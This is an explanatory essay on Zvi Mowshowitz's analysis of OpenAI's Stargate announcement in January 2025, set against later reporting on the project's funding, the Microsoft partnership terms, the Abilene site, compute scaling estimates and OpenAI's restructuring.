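# Zvi Mowshowitz on the Stargate announcement and OpenAI's compute buildout, January 2025

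## What was announced, and how did Mowshowitz read it?

Stargate is an American company that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded with several investors in January 2025 to build data centers for OpenAI's use. President Donald Trump presented it at the White House on January 21, the day after his inauguration, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle. The founders said they planned to spend $500 billion over four years on compute, the computing capacity AI companies use to train their models and run them for customers.

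Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer on AI and its risks, wrote one of the closest readings of the announcement. He once played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally, worked at the trading firm Jane Street, and founded Balsa Research, a think tank whose goals include reforming the federal law on environmental reviews. His newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, usually carries five posts a week. Mowshowitz describes it as primarily a blog about AI, with a long weekly digest that covers topics from the everyday uses of chatbots to the danger of a catastrophe. He avoids heavily political topics where he can, but that was hard with a project that a president launched in person. Many of his posts quote other people's posts at length, with his own comments in between. He warns readers that he shortens and tidies quotations without marking the changes and cannot check every fact.

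In *AI #100* (2025), his digest for the week of the inauguration, Mowshowitz mentioned Stargate only as "a claimed $500 billion private investment" and promised separate coverage soon. That coverage, *Stargate AI-1* (2025), followed in late January. It includes something Altman wrote on January 22 and ends with a weary remark about "weeks like this".

### Details as decisions

Mowshowitz opens with a comedy routine, which he remembers as Hannah Gadsby's, about how the details of a painting matter because someone chose to put each one there. He proposes to look at Stargate the same way, and lists the founders' decisions to announce the project right after Trump took office, make SoftBank responsible for finding most of the funding, reserve all the compute for OpenAI, and name the project Stargate.

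Mowshowitz also habitually takes the verbs in a corporate text literally and asks what the writers have actually promised, though he doesn't describe this habit.

Both habits can mislead. A detail may be boilerplate, a compromise among several companies' lawyers, or a leftover from an earlier plan, in which case it is poor evidence of anyone's purpose. This is partly true of the name.

The post has ten sections. In the first, Mowshowitz goes through the announcement paragraph by paragraph. Later sections cover the size of the sum, Microsoft, OpenAI's old promise of compute for safety research, SoftBank's finances, Trump's role, and the project's name. Near the end, he writes gloomily about humanity's prospects of survival.

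### The text of the announcement

*Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), which OpenAI and SoftBank signed together, begins with a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. Mowshowitz points out that a company can intend to invest money without having it or being certain to invest it, and writes that "Intends is not a strong word." Later in the post he goes further, writing that the phrase "does not sound like someone who has the money" but like someone who intends to raise it.

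The first of these claims is plainly right, but the second is weaker than he makes it look. A company with all the money already in the bank would probably also write "intends" about its 2028 spending, since plans change and lawyers prefer to avoid commitments. The word therefore can't settle whether the money existed, which Elon Musk was disputing with Altman in public.

The next sentence of the announcement uses a firmer verb: "We will begin deploying $100 billion immediately." Mowshowitz doesn't comment on it, and later describes the whole as at least a $100 billion deal with the intent to turn it into $500 billion. Had he applied his own method here, he would have noticed that a company begins deploying a sum when it spends the first dollar, and that OpenAI and SoftBank gave no date for spending the last. Some readers assumed a date, including the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, which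 wrote in *Unravelling the Stargate spin* that Stargate would spend $100 billion that year and another $400 billion over the next four. Haydn Belfield, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, also wrote of "$100 billion this year". Son was vaguer at the White House, where he spoke of $100 billion to start with and $500 billion as a goal, as Gerut (2025) reported in *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project*.

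Stargate's initial equity funders, the companies that put in money for a share of the ownership, are SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank has "financial responsibility" and OpenAI "operational responsibility", with Son as chairman. OpenAI and SoftBank list Arm, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and OpenAI as the key initial technology partners, and expect Oracle, Nvidia and OpenAI to build and operate the computing system together. OpenAI is therefore part owner, operator, technology partner and intended user, but it left finding most of the money to SoftBank.

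Mowshowitz thinks the choice of SoftBank for that job is telling. He jokes that if you want to spend far too much on a technology project and give its investors a remarkably small share, you should call Son. He then imagines Altman being told that he is "not crazy enough" and should think bigger. The joke about the investors' share is based on Son's reputation, as the announcement gives no ownership figures to support it.

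The founders also wrote that the buildout was "currently underway, starting in Texas", and that they were evaluating sites for more campuses "as we finalize definitive agreements". Mowshowitz concludes from the Texas site that the activity is real and that some of it is not new. Transformer similarly described the project that week as mostly a continuation of existing and widely reported plans. Mowshowitz could have said more about the phrase "definitive agreements". A definitive agreement is the binding contract that follows a preliminary understanding, so some of the contracts were still unfinished on the day of the launch. Ten days later OpenAI added a note to the page with a request for proposals on land and power, and another for architects and engineers to design the sites.

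The founders' stated goals were American leadership in AI, hundreds of thousands of American jobs, economic benefit for the entire world, re-industrialization and national security. Mowshowitz doesn't dispute most of these, but he objects to the jobs claim, which fits poorly with an attempt to build machines that can do people's work. He has a related objection to the announcement's closing paragraph, in which OpenAI and SoftBank look forward to developing AI, "and in particular AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person), and to enabling "creative people" to figure out how to elevate humanity with it. He replies that this "continues to miss the point of the whole enterprise". He doesn't explain the point there, but later in the post he expects AI that outdoes humans in every cognitive domain, and if that happens, it is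 strange to assume that people will be the ones deciding what to do with it.

### The name

Mowshowitz finds it absurd that anyone could choose the name Stargate "with a straight face". In the television series *Stargate SG-1*, an American military program sends teams to other planets through an alien gateway. Hostile powers repeatedly come close to enslaving or destroying Earth, and the heroes need a great deal of luck to stop them. Near the end of the first season, they learn about other "Everett branches", parallel histories like those implied by the physicist Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics. Earth has already lost in most of them, so a viewer who judges the military program only by the timeline on screen judges it much too kindly.

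Mowshowitz grants that going out quickly to find better technology may have been a reasonable gamble in the series, since Earth faced some threats it had not caused. He also quotes a more optimistic view from Roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee, who says that dangerous entities sometimes use the gates to harm us, but that the gates are quite useful once humanity has dealt with that. Mowshowitz replies by imagining a man who reads up on this history and concludes, "Let's try that plan."

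The name Stargate predates the White House announcement. In the spring of 2024, The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a supercomputer called Stargate, for which Microsoft would pay $100 billion. Kahn (2024), in *Is Microsoft’s $100 billion ‘Stargate’ OpenAI supercomputer AI’s ‘Star Wars’ moment?*, calculated that this was more than three times Microsoft's 2023 capital expenditure, the money it spent on lasting assets such as buildings and chips. This sum was also 10 to 100 times the cost of any of the company's existing data centers.

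Mowshowitz had passed on the report of that plan in his weekly digest *AI #58* (2024), where he called the name a "great choice of cautionary title" and discussed parallel timelines at more length than he would in 2025. He argued that people who learned they were living in the Stargate universe, with the program about to begin, should assume that things would go really badly within a few years. He complained that the characters neglected even basic precautions, such as guarding against a team that brings home a virus. He suggested that choosing this story as a parallel illustrated how far the real world was from taking reasonable precautions with AI.

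*Stargate AI-1* doesn't mention the 2024 plan, which is a gap in an argument about decisions. Microsoft and OpenAI already had the name, and the decision in January 2025 was to keep it and use it publicly. The name also goes back to the 1994 film, while the lost timelines come from the series, and the people who picked the name may never have seen that episode. Mowshowitz's reading works well as a joke with a warning in it, but it is weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI believed about risk.

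The earlier plan gives more support to his other suspicion, that some of the project was not new. OpenAI had been discussing a giant supercomputer called Stargate for at least ten months before Trump announced a project with that name, though the shared name does not prove that one plan grew out of the other. By the time of the announcement, the sum had grown fivefold, the single supercomputer had become a series of campuses, and SoftBank had replaced Microsoft as the company responsible for the money. OpenAI later used the name as a brand for all its data center plans, regardless of who paid for or owned the sites.

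### What became of Microsoft's exclusive deal

Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019, and the investment gave it control over where OpenAI's models ran. When the two companies extended their partnership in January 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, would "remain the exclusive cloud provider for all OpenAI workloads". That covered research, OpenAI's own products and the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Under such a deal, a fast-growing customer depends on how quickly its supplier builds capacity.

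On the day of the Stargate announcement, Microsoft (2025) published new terms with OpenAI. Microsoft gave up exclusivity on new capacity in return for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go to another provider if Microsoft declined the business. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, "primarily for research and training of models". Through 2030, Microsoft could still use OpenAI's technology in its own products, revenue would still flow in both directions, and the API would remain exclusive to Azure. OpenAI had also recently made a new, large commitment to Azure. The new terms therefore gave OpenAI more freedom mainly in training, and much less in serving models to other companies. GeekWire reported that the change cleared the way for OpenAI to work with Oracle and others on Stargate.

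Mowshowitz saw the shift in the announcement's wording. It said OpenAI would "continue to increase its consumption of Azure", which he pointed out is different from having Azure as the sole provider. He judged that the right of first refusal "seems like the right deal to make here". The only reason he gives is that Altman needed more compute, but the terms could suit both companies. Microsoft kept first claim on any of the business it wanted without having to build everything OpenAI wanted, and OpenAI no longer had to wait for Microsoft.

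Others saw a split between OpenAI and Microsoft. A commentator who posts as Smoke-Away wrote that the partnership was finished, and that Microsoft had been too slow to expand Azure and was now just another supplier. Altman replied, "Absolutely not!" He wrote that the partnership was important and would be "for a long time to come", and added, "We just need moar compute." Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, saw a pattern in how Altman treats his partners. He predicted that if Altman achieved half his dreams, he would one day dismiss the US government as no longer useful to him. Mowshowitz quotes all of this without taking a side.

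Altman was right that the partnership would last, and Smoke-Away was right about its direction. Microsoft kept its right of first refusal for nine months, until October 2025, when OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement in which Microsoft gave it up and OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. A 2026 amendment let OpenAI offer all its products on any cloud and made Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology, which runs through 2032, non-exclusive. Microsoft remained OpenAI's primary cloud partner and a major shareholder.

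Mowshowitz also asked how much of the nonprofit's equity Altman had effectively promised Microsoft to get out of the old deal. A nonprofit governed OpenAI at the time, and the company was moving toward a for-profit structure, so a larger share for Microsoft could mean a smaller one for the nonprofit. The October 2025 restructuring gave Microsoft roughly 27% of the for-profit company, worth about $135 billion. OpenAI put the stake at 32.5% excluding the effect of recent funding rounds. Neither figure settles the question, because OpenAI did not disclose what Microsoft would have received under the old terms. He also assumed that Altman paid in equity, but the payments on record are cloud contracts. In January and again in October 2025, OpenAI committed to buying more compute from Azure as Microsoft gave up some of its control over OpenAI's compute.

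## Did Stargate have the money?

The day after the White House event, Elon Musk replied to OpenAI's announcement on X, "They don't actually have the money." He added that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured" and that he had this on good authority. Altman answered "Wrong, as you surely know" and invited Musk to visit the first site, where building was already under way. He also said that what is great for the country isn't always best for Musk's companies.

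Altman had reason to bring up those companies. Musk runs xAI, which competes with OpenAI (SiliconANGLE, 2025). He had also helped found OpenAI, left it in 2018 and then sued it repeatedly, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk bashes Trump-backed $500 billion AI mega project* (2025). But he had a role in the administration promoting the project, which gave him a political reason to keep quiet. Motives can't settle whether Stargate had the money. Musk did not name his source, and Altman did not give a figure.

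CNBC asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, whether Stargate had the money. He replied, "All I know is, I'm good for my $80 billion," meaning the money Microsoft was spending on its own data centers. Mowshowitz, who reproduces all this in *Stargate AI-1*, calls Nadella's delivery perfect and thinks neither Musk nor Altman came out of the quarrel looking good.

### Mowshowitz's argument

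Mowshowitz grants that the companies collectively "absolutely have the money, or at least the ability to get the money", since they include Microsoft and Nvidia. But that doesn't mean SoftBank has it, and SoftBank was responsible for providing it. He says the Texas site doesn't prove anything either way. He reads the phrase "intends to invest" as the language of someone who still has to raise the money. He presumes that SoftBank fully expected to raise it, helped by the announcement itself, and to work out the structure and financing as it went.

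So he agrees with Musk about SoftBank's money in January 2025 without treating the project as a sham.

The argument is weakest where it counts the wealth of Microsoft and Nvidia, which were technology partners and had not agreed to fund the venture. Nadella's $80 billion was for all of Microsoft's customers. The actual funders had much less. SoftBank had roughly $30 billion of cash on hand and Oracle about $11 billion in cash and securities, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Fortune repeated. OpenAI had raised around $20 billion in total, some of it in cloud credits, and was thought to be losing money, as Data Center Dynamics noted. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, may have had more to draw on.

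The research firm SemiAnalysis, which tracks chips and data centers, reached a similar verdict that week. In *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified*, Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025) judged that Musk and Altman were both right to some extent. They wrote that SoftBank did not have "anywhere close to the money required", but that the computing cluster in Texas, which they had written about four months earlier, was real. They considered only the first phase certain, which was a portion of the first $100 billion.

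### Who was to pay for the first $100 billion

The Financial Times reported two days after the announcement that SoftBank and OpenAI would each initially commit about $15 billion and seek the rest from existing investors and lenders. Mowshowitz quotes a post, based on that report, that mocks Altman's plan as putting in this money and hoping the rest "magically appears". An unnamed source told the newspaper that the founders had not worked out the structure or the financing and "don't have the money committed". Tangermann repeated that quote in an article on the project's prospects.

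The Information almost immediately reported a higher figure. Altman had told colleagues that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion, and that OpenAI would effectively hold 40% of the venture. Later accounts of that report disagree about the other two funders, Oracle and MGX. Fortune wrote that they would contribute about $7 billion "apiece", while Data Center Dynamics gave a "combined" $7 billion and calculated that the venture still had to find $55 billion of the first $100 billion. The combined figure is more likely because it fits Altman's 40% slightly better, though he may have been rounding. OpenAI's $19 billion would be 42% of the resulting $45 billion total, but 37% of the $52 billion total if Oracle and MGX each put in $7 billion.

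The difference hardly matters for the $500 billion headline figure, since $45 billion is 9% of it and $52 billion is about 10%. The companies were also only planning to contribute this money, and OpenAI would need to sell shares or borrow to do so.

Much of the missing money was to come from debt. According to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025), SoftBank would be responsible for raising the debt, and the later $400 billion would come from current investors, new investors and lenders. The Japan Times (2025) reported that three weeks after the launch, Son was still "figuring out how to pay for it". He was considering project finance, which companies have used for oil and gas projects such as the Trans-Alaskan pipeline. The owners put up a small part of the cost, and lenders provide the rest based on the cash they expect the finished project to earn.

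A data center earns rent, so its lenders want to know who the tenant is and whether that tenant can pay for the whole lease. Musk's question of whether Stargate had the money is therefore a little beside the point. Developers seldom have the full cost of such a project in the bank, and Stargate's founders didn't need to. They needed someone with good credit to sign for the rent, and OpenAI, which wanted the compute, was not an obvious candidate.

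### Abilene

The site Altman invited Musk to visit is in Abilene, in west Texas. Crusoe, which builds data centers and the power plants for them, is developing it. Work on the first two buildings began in June 2024, seven months before the Stargate announcement. That October, Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with the investment manager Blue Owl and the advisory firm Primary Digital Infrastructure to develop the two buildings. JPMorgan arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), a press release from Blue Owl's lawyers. A single large tenant had already signed a long-term lease for the whole 206-megawatt project.

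That tenant was Oracle. In March 2025 Crusoe began six more buildings, which would bring the site to 1.2 gigawatts (GW, a billion watts), and Crusoe (2025) put the enlarged joint venture at $15 billion. According to the research firm Sacra, about $9.6 billion of this was JPMorgan debt and $5 billion was equity from Crusoe and Blue Owl, and the lease runs for 15 years. Oracle also owns the chips and runs the site in its cloud service, and OpenAI uses the compute.

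The evidence favors a July 2025 Wall Street Journal report that SoftBank was not funding Abilene or another site in Denton, Texas, although OpenAI called both of them Stargate and SoftBank held the trademark. Gil summarized that report in *OpenAI and Softbank's $500 Billion Data Center Project Is Already Stumbling*. Crusoe named its funding partners when it announced Abilene's second phase, and SoftBank was not one of them. The contrary evidence is one sentence in an Associated Press article, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*. O'Brien (2026) wrote there of Abilene that SoftBank "was also an investment partner", but he gave no amount and may have had the wider Stargate project in mind.

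Mowshowitz was therefore right that the Abilene site proved nothing about SoftBank. Altman had answered a claim about SoftBank's money by pointing to buildings that others were paying for. But Mowshowitz doesn't mention that Abilene proved OpenAI could get one of the world's largest data centers without SoftBank's money, as long as a company like Oracle signed the lease.

Construction took longer than Crusoe had planned. It expected to power up the second phase in mid-2026, but only two of the eight buildings were running that March, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers by satellite, counted four that spring. By November, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* put the site at about 824 megawatts of IT power and the capital cost at $31.2 billion. IT power excludes cooling, so subtracting it from the planned 1.2 GW doesn't show how much was left to build. The site ranked third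 in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, behind Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana and Musk's Colossus 2. OpenAI says it trained its model GPT-5.5 at Abilene.

In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that the two companies had given up on adding about 600 megawatts at Abilene after talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*, Oracle called the coverage of Abilene false and said that work there was moving at a record pace. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, did not dispute that the expansion was off but gave a different reason, saying that OpenAI had considered expanding and chose to put the capacity elsewhere. Within weeks Microsoft had taken the adjoining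 land for two buildings of its own, which were under construction by July, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*.

### From a company to a brand

The venture did very little while the buildings in Abilene went up. In June 2025 Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, said on an earnings call that Stargate had not yet formed, as Asianet Newsable recalled a month later. On July 21 the Wall Street Journal reported that the venture had not closed any data center deals. SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed about basic matters such as where to build, and they had scaled back their near-term goal to one small data center by the end of the year, probably in Ohio. Axios' *OpenAI's data center ambitions collide with reality* (2025) contrasted this with the January pledge of an immediate $100 billion. SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, later blamed the slow progress on long negotiations and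 decisions about locations, Cyprus Mail (2025) reported.

The day after the Journal's report, OpenAI announced a contract for Oracle to develop another 4.5 GW of capacity for it in the United States. SoftBank had no part in the deal. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) described Stargate as the company's "overarching AI infrastructure platform", covering its work with Oracle, SoftBank and the cloud company CoreWeave. Six months earlier, Stargate had been the name of a new company with four funders and a chairman.

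Five more sites followed in September. Oracle would develop three, in Shackelford County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, and Wisconsin, and SoftBank would develop two, in Lordstown in Ohio and Milam County in Texas. OpenAI (2025) counted nearly 7 GW of planned capacity in all and over $400 billion of investment over three years. The contract with Oracle accounted for more than $300 billion, though over five years. SoftBank had "financial responsibility" for Stargate, but its two sites could reach only 1.5 GW within 18 months, about a fifth of the planned capacity.

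The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* summarizes an early 2026 report by The Information. The joint venture had no staff and was not developing any data centers, and people involved called it a "shelved idea". OpenAI had tried to build its own data centers, but lenders would not commit billions to a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. It then returned to Oracle and SoftBank and made a separate deal with each. Oracle and OpenAI agreed to share the cost of delays and overruns.

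The deal with SoftBank was for a site in Milam County. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, would develop and own the site, while OpenAI would control the design and sign a long lease. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the lease was for 1.2 GW and that it and SoftBank were each investing $500 million in SB Energy. SoftBank was finally putting money into data centers for OpenAI, but OpenAI was matching it, and the sum was a small fraction of the $19 billion Altman had described to his colleagues.

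By that spring the Financial Times was reporting that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers* repeats some of the newspaper's details about OpenAI's standing as a tenant. OpenAI had paused a British project, citing regulation and energy costs, and a British minister replied that only OpenAI's financing environment had changed. In Norway, Microsoft took over a lease OpenAI had been expected to hold. One source preferred Microsoft as a tenant because it was "more creditworthy".

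### The 10 gigawatts

In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 29, 2026), OpenAI wrote that in January 2025 it had "committed to securing 10GW" in the United States by 2029. It said it had already passed this mark, adding more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days.

The January 2025 announcement by OpenAI and SoftBank gives no figure in gigawatts. The 10 GW figure appears in OpenAI's July 2025 post, which says the company had announced a commitment at the White House "to invest $500 billion into 10 gigawatts". OpenAI's April 2026 post kept the 10 GW but gave no dollar figure. It also replaced "invest" with "securing", which OpenAI can do by signing contracts. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) confirmed that OpenAI meant the word this way and had signed contracts for 10 GW. OpenAI did not list the contracts, so readers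 can't work out how much of the capacity came from the original partners.

The technology writer Siegler, in *Stargate Powers Some Gaslights*, accused OpenAI of meeting its goal by "completely changing the field on which they play". OpenAI says that "financing models and partnership structures may evolve" and that what matters is capacity coming online at scale and on time. That is reasonable for a buyer of compute, which doesn't need a joint venture with SoftBank if Oracle will build the same thing. But Siegler is right that the goal changed. The original promise was that a new company would invest $500 billion, and OpenAI can't keep that promise by signing contracts for 10 GW. The 10 GW milestone also falls short of OpenAI's own standard, because it counts capacity under contract rather than capacity coming online.

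OpenAI had also missed an earlier version of the target. In September 2025 it expected to secure the full 10 GW by the end of that year. The Decoder reported that it fell short of doing so through SoftBank and Oracle, and turned to Amazon, Google and others for more compute. It was still well ahead of the 2029 deadline.

### Musk and Mowshowitz, measure by measure

Musk was right that the founders did not have $500 billion, or even the first $100 billion, in cash. His figure for SoftBank is harder to judge. He was wrong if "secured" meant cash, since SoftBank had $30 billion on hand, but he may well have been right if it meant money formally set aside for Stargate, since in February Son was still looking for a way to pay. Mowshowitz made the safer claim that SoftBank had yet to raise the money, and everything reported since supports it.

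Mowshowitz was closer to right than Musk about whether the money could be raised, though not quite for the reason he gave. Plenty of companies were willing to finance data centers for OpenAI, but they mostly did so outside the venture. He presumed that SoftBank expected to fund the venture, but little came of that in the venture's first year. SoftBank could find large sums when it wanted to. In July 2025 it was leading a funding round in which OpenAI hoped to raise up to $40 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2025). But that money bought shares in OpenAI, so it doesn't count as funding for Stargate, even if OpenAI later spent some of it on compute.

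Neither man made a forecast about contracted capacity, the compute that a company has signed agreements to use. By that measure, anyone who took Musk's post to mean that the buildout would collapse for lack of funds was wrong, because OpenAI had contracted its 10 GW within 16 months. But those contracts also commit OpenAI to pay. People had asked in January 2025 whether SoftBank could fund construction, but by 2026 the better question was whether OpenAI could afford the rent. It had just raised $110 billion, and some analysts still thought it could run out of cash by mid-2027, according to Tom's Hardware.

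The doubters' strongest remaining case concerns operating capacity, the compute that is built, powered and in use. Abilene was running at a scale that few sites in the world could match, but the project predated the venture. In spring 2026, Epoch AI found that the Shackelford County site, which is planned to reach 2 GW by the end of 2028, still had no capacity in operation.

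## Was $500 billion a lot, and what did it mean for scaling and safety?

Five hundred billion dollars over four years is $125 billion a year, all for one company's use. Mowshowitz compared this with Microsoft's $80 billion a year for all its customers. He multiplied that by five to get $400 billion, and bet that Microsoft's yearly spending would rise enough to bring the five-year total above $500 billion. Using five years instead of four makes the comparison slightly favorable to Microsoft, since four years at $80 billion comes to only $320 billion.

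He gave no dates for his five years. If they run from January 2025 to December 2029, he has almost won already. These are Microsoft's capital expenditures from April 2025 onward:

| Period | Capital expenditure |
| --- | --- |
| April–June 2025 | $24.2 billion |
| July 2025–June 2026 | over $145 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $45.2 billion |
| October–December 2026 (forecast) | over $50 billion |

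The first figure comes from GeekWire, the second from Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*, and the last two from Herrera (2026), *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. Together they total more than $264 billion over 21 months, excluding the first quarter of 2025. To reach $500 billion, Microsoft would need to spend about $79 billion a year from 2027 to 2029, less than half of the roughly $170 billion it expects to spend in 2026. If it keeps up the 2026 pace, it will reach $500 billion in the spring of 2028, within four years.

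The totals cover the whole company, and some of the growth in spending did not add compute. In April 2026 Microsoft expected to spend about $190 billion that year, but attributed $25 billion of this to higher component prices. The forecast later fell, with no sign that Microsoft wanted to build less. In July Microsoft lowered it to $175 billion because it had lengthened the assumed life of its buildings. This accounting change meant that more of its future data center leases would count as operating leases, which it excludes from capital expenditure. By October the forecast was $170 billion, and Herrera reported that outside suppliers had delivered some capacity late.

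### Large for OpenAI, less so for the field

Mowshowitz granted that $500 billion was a lot if all of it went to OpenAI and the companies would not have spent it anyway. But he thought it was "not a sea change", because people in the field already expected investment on this scale and some of it had already begun.

When Haydn Belfield made this kind of comparison, one commenter objected that Microsoft's spending was itself "wildly out of the ordinary", so it could hardly show that Stargate was normal. Belfield agreed, and compared the whole buildout to the railways and the interstate highways. He was only denying that Stargate was the sole effort, a Manhattan Project for AI.

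The industry totals mostly support Mowshowitz, though less clearly at the time he wrote. According to Quartz (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025. Herrera put their expected total for 2026 at more than $700 billion. Stargate's $125 billion a year was 56% of what the four companies spent in 2024, but only 30% of their 2025 spending and about 18% of the total expected for 2026. A reader in January 2025 who knew only the 2024 figure had some reason to be startled. Stargate's headline figure may also have pushed rivals to spend more, which would make their later spending weaker evidence that the project was not unusual.

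### What the money could train

Mowshowitz also considered the sum modest compared with what the largest training runs would need. He quoted Yusuf Mahmood, who called Stargate "totally consistent" with estimates that Epoch AI published in August 2024.

The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examines whether power, chips, data or delays inside the computing system would stop this growth by 2030. It concludes that a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP (arithmetic operations) would probably be feasible by then. That is about 10,000 times the roughly 2×10²⁵ FLOP used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, an increase similar to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

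Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which needed about 27 megawatts, including cooling and other overhead. A training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that less precise arithmetic would double the efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Meta's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. The researchers estimated that the necessary cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

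Mahmood was right that the sums match. But the researchers asked what was feasible and expressly left open whether anyone would pay for it, which Stargate's founders were offering to do. The comparison is also partly circular, because Epoch AI had cited press reports about the 2024 plan for a Stargate supercomputer as evidence that companies were preparing for this scale. If one cluster costs hundreds of billions of dollars, $500 billion is about the price of a cluster for the largest training run Epoch AI thought likely by 2030. Mowshowitz undersold that sum when he said it was "not a lot" compared with a leading lab's future needs.

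OpenAI's partners, however, are spreading the buildout across seven sites in five states rather than building one cluster, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The sites have a little over 9 GW planned in total, and the largest, in Doña Ana County, would reach 2.2 GW. As far as Epoch AI can tell, no other company plans a 6 GW site by 2028 either. In November 2026, the largest site in operation was Amazon's in Indiana, with 1.037 GW of IT power. The largest under construction was Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should reach about 2.263 GW in 2028. Cooling might add a fifth to that.

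Developers can in principle join several sites into one training run, but they need very fast links to do it. In the usual method, each group of chips works through its own portion of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. All the groups then have to combine their results before any of them can start the next step. For a model with N parameters at eight bits each, and links that carry F bits a second, Epoch AI calculates the time for one exchange as

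t = 2 × 8N/F + 2L

where L is the time a signal takes to travel around the network and back. Take a model with 10 trillion parameters and ignore L. Over links of one terabit a second, each exchange takes 160 seconds, so a run of a million steps would spend about five years just on exchanges. At four petabits a second, the low end of what Epoch AI considered on trend, each exchange takes 0.04 seconds and the million exchanges take 11 hours. The researchers therefore expected bandwidth to be a smaller obstacle than power.

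Timing and competing uses are harder to overcome. Abilene was due for completion in 2026 and most of the other sites in late 2028, by which time Abilene's chips will be old. OpenAI also needs compute to serve customers and to test ideas before committing to a large run. So $500 billion spread over seven sites and four years buys a great deal of compute, but OpenAI can't use all of it for one model.

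The money may still buy very large training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run two years ahead could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100 chips. The Shackelford County and Doña Ana sites should each hold the equivalent of more than four million when finished.

### A $170 billion company with a $500 billion bill

Investors had recently valued OpenAI at about $170 billion, by Mowshowitz's figure, and other investors were proposing to spend $500 billion on data centers for its exclusive use. The new investors could get their money back only if OpenAI earned enough to pay for the compute, and a company that could pay that much should surely be worth more than $170 billion.

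One explanation Mowshowitz considered for OpenAI's low valuation was that its compute suppliers would keep the profits, like people who get rich selling pickaxes to gold miners who barely break even. He thought this was possible but odd to assume, because a successful OpenAI could spread its model development costs over many more customers, which should improve its margins.

He preferred the other explanation, that the $170 billion covered only the part of OpenAI that outsiders could buy. OpenAI had limited how much its investors could earn, and any profit above the limits belonged to its nonprofit parent. If OpenAI had a one in ten chance of becoming worth $10 trillion and would otherwise be worth nothing, its expected value would be $1 trillion. But if investors' claims stopped at $1.5 trillion, their part would be worth only $150 billion.

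Mowshowitz left out a more ordinary solution to the puzzle. The founders only intended to spend the $500 billion, and they would presumably spend the later portions only if the earlier ones paid off. If OpenAI failed in 2026, nobody would build its 2028 data centers. OpenAI's valuation could be lower than the planned spending because it averaged over success and failure, while most of the spending depended on success. The gap had closed by October 2025, when Microsoft's stake after OpenAI's restructuring implied that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

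### The "largest theft"

If the nonprofit owned most of OpenAI's expected future value, converting OpenAI to an ordinary for-profit company could take that value from the nonprofit. Mowshowitz called the planned conversion a contender for "the largest theft in the history of the world".

OpenAI had defended its plan to restructure a few weeks before, in *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve to Advance Our Mission* (2024). It said that it needed far more capital than its founders had imagined, and that investors at that scale wanted conventional shares with no limit on returns. It also said the nonprofit would receive shares at a fair price set by independent advisers and become one of the best-funded charities in history. SoftBank's terms for leading OpenAI's 2025 funding round support the point about investors, because SoftBank reserved the right to invest less if OpenAI had not restructured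 by the end of the year.

In the October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the new company, worth about $130 billion. It also got a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It kept the power to appoint the company's board, a concession OpenAI had made that May after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring also removed the limits on investors' returns.

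Mowshowitz published *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* (2025) that week. He acknowledged that the nonprofit had kept some control, but argued that it had given up a much larger financial claim, and estimated the loss at hundreds of billions of dollars.

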